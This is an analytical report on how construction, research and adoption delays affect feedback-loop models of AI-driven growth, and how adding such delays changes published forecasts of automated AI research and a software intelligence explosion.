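Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors model a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one research sector can make research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let AI researchers run more experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and part of the extra income pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

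A simple version with two technologies shows how sectors can sustain each other. Suppose software gets 1 percent better. Let A be the further improvement in software, in percent, that this directly produces, and let D be the improvement in hardware. If hardware gets 1 percent better, let B be the further improvement in hardware and C the improvement in software. When A and B are both below one, neither technology can keep accelerating alone. Together they can if

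C × D > (1 − A) × (1 − B)

With A at 0.8, B at 0.2, C at 0.8 and D at 0.4, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.16, so progress accelerates. The economic loop would raise all four numbers, because extra income can pay for both kinds of research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

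The six years come from a type of growth model in which research improves technology immediately. A fixed delay in every channel would rule out the singularity, though growth could still be very fast. If each cycle through the hardware sector takes three years, only two cycles fit into the six. The simulation may already include some of the delay indirectly, since past chip trends reflect how long factories took to build. But those trends cannot show how quickly chip production would increase after a sudden jump in demand.

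The routes more likely to sustain acceleration also seem to be the slower ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of AI similarly finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

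Some models limit how fast the physical economy can respond. *GATE* (2025), which links AI development, automation and the wider economy, includes capital-adjustment constraints. In growth models, such constraints usually make very rapid investment more expensive. They slow a building boom but can still let some of the new chips arrive soon, whereas a lag delays all of them until the factory opens.

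### Building chips, data centres and power supplies

Designing a chip can be fairly quick. Google's first specialised AI chip, the TPU, went from design to use in data centres in about 15 months. If existing factories have spare capacity, or can switch from making other chips, production can start soon after the design is finished.

A new factory takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its first factory in Japan took under three years from the start of construction to volume production. Both factories used methods TSMC already had. If AI found a better way to make chips, engineers would have to develop the machines for it before they could build a factory that used it.

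Companies can build data centres much faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. It relied partly on portable gas turbines, because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity.

Electricity is often the slower part. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), puts the main bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years. They are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. These waits can overlap, so adding them up would overstate the delay. A developer can order transformers while waiting for a grid connection, but the data centre cannot run at full power until it has both.

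More money has not removed these delays. According to the IEA, five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centres, than the world invests in oil and gas production. Yet bottlenecks have kept the agency's central projection of data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025.

Computing capacity can grow rapidly despite long waits. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Companies had ordered much of the new capacity years earlier, and it will keep growing if they place larger orders every year. The lag matters more when AI suddenly makes computing more valuable than anyone had planned for.

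Part of the wait for power is administrative. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in connection queues around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These projects include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts in the near term.

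Other developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that gas plants built at data centres could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But gas turbines are also a bottleneck, so if many developers do this, they may just end up in a queue for turbines instead.

These cases suggest that one cycle of the hardware loop could take about two years if existing factories and power supplies have spare capacity, and five or more if new factories and power supplies are both needed. This estimate is rough, and the cycle could be shorter if planners expect the demand and start building before the better chip exists.

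### The average delay across the economy

The economic loop covers research of every kind, so its delay is an average over very different projects. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, put the average delay between American research spending and its benefits at 6.5 years. They combine three kinds of work:

| Kind of research | Share of spending | Assumed delay | Contribution to the average |
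|---|---|---|---|
| Developing products and processes | 63% | 3 years | 1.9 years |
| Applied research | 20% | 6 years | 1.2 years |
| Basic research | 17% | 20 years | 3.4 years |

Basic research accounts for a sixth of the spending but more than half of the average delay, so the delay for most research spending is well under 6.5 years.

The figures for product development rest on fairly direct evidence, though some of it is old. In a survey that Jones and Summers cite, 45 percent of firms reported one to two years between research and a product, 40 percent reported two to five years, and 5 percent reported more than five. Sales take longer to peak. A 1971 study of 19 manufacturing industries found that growth continued until the ninth year after the research. Jones and Summers also try more cautious delays of 5, 10 and 30 years for the three kinds of work, which raise the average delay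 to about 10 years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, provide a second benchmark, for government research outside defence. They calculate that if Congress fully funded the research increases it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, productivity would start to rise within a few years and be 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher after seven years or more. This timing is closer to an average lag of 6.5 years than to the instant effect in most growth models or the 24-year peak on the older farm curve.

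A delay of 6.5 years does little to weaken the case for funding research. Jones and Summers calculate that a dollar of research brings 13.3 dollars of benefits with no delay and 9.6 dollars with that delay. A feedback loop is more sensitive to delay, because each round cannot start until the previous one has had some effect.

In a loop, the spread of delays matters as well as the average. If an economic loop had a strength of 2 and every effect took 6.5 years, a small lead would grow by about 11 percent a year. With the three separate delays in the table, it would grow by 14.5 percent, because product development pays off early. (This is an original calculation. It assumes that a dollar of each kind of research contributes equally to the loop, which nobody has shown.)

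### A fast loop joined to a slow one

A cycle of the software loop takes months, while a cycle of the hardware loop takes years. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and a delay of half a year, and the hardware loop adds 0.4 after three years. These numbers are invented, and the results in this part are original calculations. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined strength of 1.2 is above 1.

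When research is so fast that only the waiting limits progress, the growth rate s of a small lead must satisfy

1 = 0.8 × exp(−0.5 × s) + 0.4 × exp(−3 × s)

The first term is the contribution of the lead half a year ago, and the second is that of the lead three years ago. The solution is a growth rate of about 15 percent a year, continuously compounded. If the whole 1.2 arrived after half a year, the rate would be about 36 percent.

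Before it settled at 15 percent, this combined loop could appear to be dying away. If it starts with a single 10 percent improvement, and we ignore compounding, software alone adds 8 percent after half a year, 6.4 percent after a year, and only 3.3 percent after two and a half years. In the third year, the first hardware gains arrive and the half-yearly improvement rises to 6.6 percent. It does not pass the original 10 percent until six and a half years after the start. A forecaster who judged the loop on its first two years would conclude that its strength was 0.8.

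The table shows which delay matters more. The left column keeps the software strength at 0.8, and the right column raises it to 1.2, enough for the software loop to accelerate on its own. The hardware strength is 0.4 except in the last row.

| Delays | Software strength 0.8 | Software strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software half a year, hardware three years | 15% | 53% |
| Software delay halved | 18% | 85% |
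| Hardware delay halved | 23% | 68% |
| No hardware loop | lead shrinks | 36% |

When software cannot sustain itself, halving the hardware delay helps more than halving the software delay. When software can sustain itself, the order reverses.

In the weaker case, the software loop amplifies gains from hardware. Each hardware gain sets off further rounds of software improvement, which eventually bring the total to 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the original gain. This raises the hardware loop's effective strength from 0.4 to 2, but each trip around that loop still takes at least three years. The growth rate therefore cannot exceed (ln 2)/3, or about 23 percent a year, even if software research takes no time. When the fast loop is below the threshold, long lags limit the growth rate.

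If the slow route took 6.5 years instead of three, growth would fall from 15 to about 8 percent. Forecasters who think the software loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself therefore need good estimates of how long factories, power supplies and adoption take. Much rougher estimates are enough for those who think the loop is well above the threshold for sustaining itself, at least until progress needs more chips.

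### Longer queues behind faster research

AI might shorten these delays, but so far it has sped up some stages of research much more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and mostly spending the time on more research. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

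Checking AI's output takes up part of the time it saves. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Peter Hall of Scientific American. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall notes that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. He adds that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. The survey also records where scientists think they wait, but doesn't measure how long.

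A growing backlog can lengthen the research lag even if no stage gets slower. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and used to produce 100, but with AI it produces 150. After four years, 200 ideas are waiting, and if the laboratory tests them in order, a new idea waits two years. The laboratory still tests 100 ideas a year, so progress has not slowed, and it might even speed up if AI helps to pick the best ideas to test first. Average lag is then a poor measure of progress, because the weak ideas may wait for ever.

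Robots could increase the number of experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that they can still run only a limited range, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

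Software seems to face this problem too, even though testing it requires no growing seasons or patients. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the whole range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made up to 180 percent more changes to code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and finished only 30 percent more releases.

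Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They also found that releases of new apps had risen across four large marketplaces since the middle of 2025, especially in Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones. Only the second explanation is an adoption lag, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

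The 30 percent figure suggests that AI's help weakens on the way to final output. This would weaken a feedback loop rather than delay it, since an app that nobody finishes is never released. It is unclear how far this applies to AI laboratories, whose research code does not need to attract customers. The study also counts releases without measuring their quality or size, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

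How much such bottlenecks slow research depends on how much of the work AI takes over. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In his model, a small improvement in AI speeds up research in proportion to the share of the budget spent on machines. If that share is 20 percent, making AI 10 percent more productive speeds up research by about 2 percent.

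Jones's formula can also be used to calculate how much infinitely productive AI would speed up research. Demirer and colleagues estimate that human effort and AI output substitute very poorly for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that value, such AI would speed up research about 2.5-fold if it did half of all tasks and about 22-fold if it did 90 percent (both figures are original calculations). This supports the finding that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation keeps spreading to new tasks.

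The formula overestimates the speedup for tasks that consist of waiting. It assumes that a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining human tasks and finish them sooner. Money can pay for more code reviewers or chip designers, but it cannot make patients in a clinical trial show results earlier, and it has so far done little to shorten the wait for electrical transformers.

### Will firms adopt AI faster than earlier technologies?

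Adoption is the last delay in the economic loop, and the most disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful products, and the changes in jobs, organisations and laws that let people benefit. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

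Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the number of users is a misleading measure of AI adoption. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they similarly warn that producing more papers does not necessarily bring more scientific progress.

Demirer and colleagues, however, say generative AI is distinctive in how quickly it spreads. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need, so a company can give all its staff a new model in a day. By contrast, farmers who wanted hybrid corn had to wait for breeders to develop seed for their region. AI can also make its own adoption easier by connecting old software to new, translating instructions or answering employees' questions.

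*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), quotes a more ambitious version of this reply, in which millions of automated engineers could solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything" once AI automates AI research. The same passage includes the caveat that regulation or social choices could easily slow the spread of AI in medicine and law. Even if automated engineers solve the technical problems, a hospital may have a working product for years before its managers, insurers and regulators agree to its use.

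The figures on working hours are from before AI agents could do long tasks, so they probably understate current use by a wide margin. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to AI within sixteen months, but they build AI for a living, so they aren't typical of the wider economy.

New ideas may also have begun to spread more slowly from leading firms to others. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research on American firms over more than four decades. The research found that firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and could still turn those ideas into growth. Something that affected all firms was holding growth back. Slower diffusion is one possible cause, along with an ageing workforce and political favours for large companies. If diffusion is the cause, a large increase in AI-generated ideas could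 widen the gap between leading firms and the rest before it raised total output much.

The effect of AI adoption on the feedback loop depends on which firms adopt it. The technological route needs chip designers, factory operators and makers of power equipment to use AI well. These firms are relatively few and have strong commercial reasons to hurry. The economic route depends on ordinary firms, whose spending on AI provides the revenue that pays for more chips. Investors now pay for chips before that revenue arrives. If adoption took much longer than investors expected, they would probably cut back, and the next round of construction would have to wait for revenue from customers.

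## What delay changes in published forecasts of AI progress

Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so forecasts of a sudden acceleration mostly rely on the software feedback loop. In the equations behind these forecasts, an improvement usually helps with further research immediately. Adding a realistic delay shifts some forecasts by years and barely changes others.

### Ten times faster within a year and a half

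Chan and colleagues project that progress will be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They start with software whose training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. In their equation, AI's help to research (m in the earlier model) is 1.40 and rising difficulty (d) is 1.01. Because of this difference, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings therefore take about 17 months, after which progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start.

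The ninth doubling takes only about 15 days, but the largest training runs last three months or more, and the equation has no term for that delay. Whether it needs one depends on how the software improves. Chan and colleagues consider two extreme cases. In the first, better software only reduces the compute needed to run existing models, so a laboratory can run more AI researchers almost immediately. In the second, better software makes training more efficient, and the laboratory has to train a new model before its research speeds up.

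The table adds a fixed delay to the second case. The calculations are original and assume that capability was already rising at today's pace before full automation, as in the running start described earlier.

| Delay | Pace one year after full automation | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times today's | 1.25 years |
| Three months | 1.7 times | about 3 years |
| Six months | 1.5 times | nearly 5 years |
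| One year | 1.3 times | about 8 years |

(The first row is a little below 17 months because Chan and colleagues round up the number of doublings and treat the pace as constant within each one.)

A three-month delay has such a large effect because, in this model, a rising pace can be at most 1.40/1.01, or about 1.386, times what it was one delay earlier. Over seven delays the pace can therefore rise at most 9.8-fold, so a tenfold rise takes more than seven delays.

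A fixed delay is a harsh assumption, since better software can also shorten training. In Forethought's analysis of retraining, each doubling of the pace then requires one extra doubling of efficiency. Based on Chan and colleagues' numbers, that means 3.6 doublings of efficiency instead of 2.6 for each doubling of the pace. Progress then reaches the tenfold pace after about 21 months, close to the original projection.

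The delay would also matter much less if most improvements needed no new training run. If more than 72 percent of AI's help to research came from changes usable immediately, that part alone would outweigh the rising difficulty and keep the loop accelerating.

With a fixed six-month delay, progress a year after full automation would be only 1.5 times as fast as before. An observer using current measurements could easily miss a change of that size, since published estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up already range from 1.1 to 2.9.

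### Fitting several years of progress into one

Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson and Houlden mainly measure how much more efficiently AI reaches the same performance, and express the gains as extra researchers working in parallel. The basic growth equation for this approach adds those researchers without delay, which is close to accurate when the gains come from lower running costs.

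In such a model, automation speeds up research in two ways. It adds many AI researchers, and those researchers then improve AI. A delay affects only the second, but the first may not last long on its own, because the larger workforce quickly uses up the easier ideas and research then slows until better AI arrives.

If automation immediately makes research five times as fast, and m and d have the values given by Chan and colleagues, a one-year delay allows about 2.0 years of software progress, measured at the old pace, in the first year. A six-month delay allows 2.8 years, and a three-month delay allows 3.9. Without any delay, progress in the equation becomes infinite in just over three months. The fivefold boost is invented and the calculations are this report's own. They imply that three years of progress in one year requires a delay of roughly five months, which is within the range of plausible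 generation times. Ten years of progress in one would require a larger boost, stronger feedback or a much shorter delay.

Forethought's spreadsheet model, described earlier, is a separate check on the fastest scenarios. The table shows four versions of the model, which differ in how many times software must double before software research becomes twice as fast. In the first three, software initially doubles every 1.1 to 1.4 months, and in the last it doubles every half month.

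| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take 3 to 3.5 times as long in every row. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter, or gains from running AI more efficiently and from post-training are large. Forethought's model leaves out those two kinds of gains, so it probably overstates the delay. It also assumes that a laboratory can keep training the same AI system continuously, which could lead it to understate the delay.

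### Dates for automated coding and odds for what follows

The AI Futures Project's model covers a longer period, divided into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading laboratory. In the second, AI becomes as good as the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The announcement of the model gives no separate figure for the wait between an improvement and its use in research, but a longer wait would affect the first stage much less than the third.

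The date of the first stage comes mainly from extrapolating METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Each point on that trend represents a finished model, so the trend already includes the time that laboratories spent on training. Adding the whole delay would count that time twice. Only AI's recent help, which has not yet shown up in finished models, could change the date.

Other assumptions have moved the forecast much further. In December 2025, the project reported that its new model put a related milestone, the superhuman coder, three to five years later than its previous model did. In the comparison that showed a five-year difference, about two years came from a smaller contribution by AI before coding is fully automated, and another year came from counting the computing that experiments need. The shape of the trend in task length matters as much. With Daniel Kokotajlo's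 settings, a purely exponential trend delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, but an exponential trend at the faster recent rate gives 2030.

The forecast dates have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revised the model and moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, an ancestor of this one, originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

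For the third stage, the December 2025 model estimates whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take less time than the last if only research taste improved. At the median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.8. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster, so the strength is above one. In 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the project's earlier model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to a strength of about 2. The conversions to loop strength are this report's own. A delay alone would not move a simulation across the threshold of one, so it would leave the 38 percent unchanged.

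Delay could greatly change the forecast's dates. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, within a year of automated coding. Even with a feedback strength of 2, six-month rounds would let feedback raise the pace of progress at most fourfold in that year. Better research taste also probably requires a better-trained model, so the wait for training is harder to avoid here than in a forecast based on lower running costs.

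Lifland's other adjustments also involve lags. The model gives a 43 percent chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding, and he raises this to 60 percent, partly because the model omits AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. He thinks a year might be enough for these effects to make a substantial difference, despite their longer lead times. But a hardware cycle may take two years with spare factory capacity and five or more without it. Three years leave room for one cycle if chipmakers have spare capacity or start building early, so the 60 percent figure depends on one of those conditions.

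METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches similar dates with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as large. The efficiency range is so wide that a delay of a few months would probably account for little of the uncertainty about how far AI gets by then.

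### A gap of 72 years that shrinks to five months

In his scenarios, Burtsev assumes a fixed half-year delay before an improvement raises the productivity of further research. He places today's AI at 0 on a scale that ends at 1, the limit of what the current research paradigm can achieve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI, is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. These positions are illustrative.

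Without feedback, research would reach AGI in 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match an expert survey with a median of 2050. Superintelligence takes another 72 years because progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit. He then strengthens the feedback while keeping everything else the same. The second column of the table is calculated from his formula for loop strength.

| Scenario | Highest loop strength | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval |
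|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 1.1 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Even the smooth scaling scenario, where the loop stays far below the threshold of one, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weak scenario, the loop is above the threshold only briefly and falls back below it well before AGI, but the progress made during that period remains.

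The last interval, 0.45 years, is shorter than the half-year delay, so when AI crosses the superintelligence threshold in this scenario, researchers are still using AI from before the AGI threshold. That older AI already makes progress between the two thresholds about 160 times as fast as it would be without feedback. A fixed delay rules out a singularity but allows a very large jump within a single round. No one would have time to study how AGI affects research before superintelligence arrived.

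The main scenarios vary only the strength of the feedback, so they can't show the effect of the delay. The next table shows two of them with different delays, using Burtsev's equation. The half-year row contains his published results, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Delay | Weak: years to AGI | Weak: interval | Rapid: years to AGI | Rapid: interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 11.4 years | 2.9 | 5 days |
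| Half a year | 12.9 | 11.8 years | 4.5 | 0.45 years |
| One year | 13.5 | 12.3 years | 5.6 | 0.8 years |

In the weak scenario, a one-year delay lengthens each period by less than 10 percent. In the rapid scenario, the same delay almost doubles the time until AGI and accounts for nearly all of the interval between the thresholds. But even with the delay, AI passes from one threshold to the other within a single round.

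Burtsev also models three ways of organising research, with different delays. These runs don't isolate the effect of the delay either, because other settings change with it. Competing closed laboratories have a delay of 0.3 years and reach AGI after 10.4 years. Global competition has a delay of one year but reaches AGI sooner, after 9.0 years, because Burtsev assumes that the rivals put in more effort. An open ecosystem has a half-year delay and the shortest interval between the thresholds, 2.8 years, because its laboratories learn so much from one another.

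Shortages of chips and power could matter more than the delay within laboratories. In another set of runs, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If capacity is already eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, the remaining 12.5-fold increase takes about ten years. This limit would barely affect the weak scenario, but it would lengthen the rapid scenario's interval from five months to a decade. That growth rate is very low by recent standards. If capacity grew 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as the computing used to train leading models, the wait would be less than two years, still several times the five months that software alone would need.

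### Which claims depend on the delay

Some forecasts can safely leave out generation time, although Ord calls it a neglected parameter. The table groups the forecasts by the kind of claim they make.

| Forecast | Delay assumed | Effect of a longer delay | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: the loop accelerates on research taste alone in 38% of simulations | no separate figure | none | whether acceleration happens |
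| AI Futures Project: date of automated coding | mostly contained in the past trend | small | when it becomes visible |
| Chan and colleagues: early signs after full automation | none | with six months, the pace after a year is 1.5 times today's instead of 3.6 | when it becomes visible |
| Chan and colleagues: tenfold pace within 1.5 years | none | about 3 years with a fixed three-month delay, 21 months if training shortens as progress speeds up | how fast it goes |
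| Davidson and Houlden: more than three years of progress in one | none in the basic equation | large if a round takes more than a few months | how fast it goes |
| AI Futures Project: superintelligence within a year of automated coding | no separate figure | large | how fast it goes |
| Burtsev: weak scenario | half a year | small | how fast it goes |
| Burtsev: rapid scenario | half a year | the interval grows from 0.45 to 0.8 years with a one-year delay | how fast it goes |
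| Burtsev: limit of the current paradigm | half a year | none, though AI approaches it later | how far it gets |
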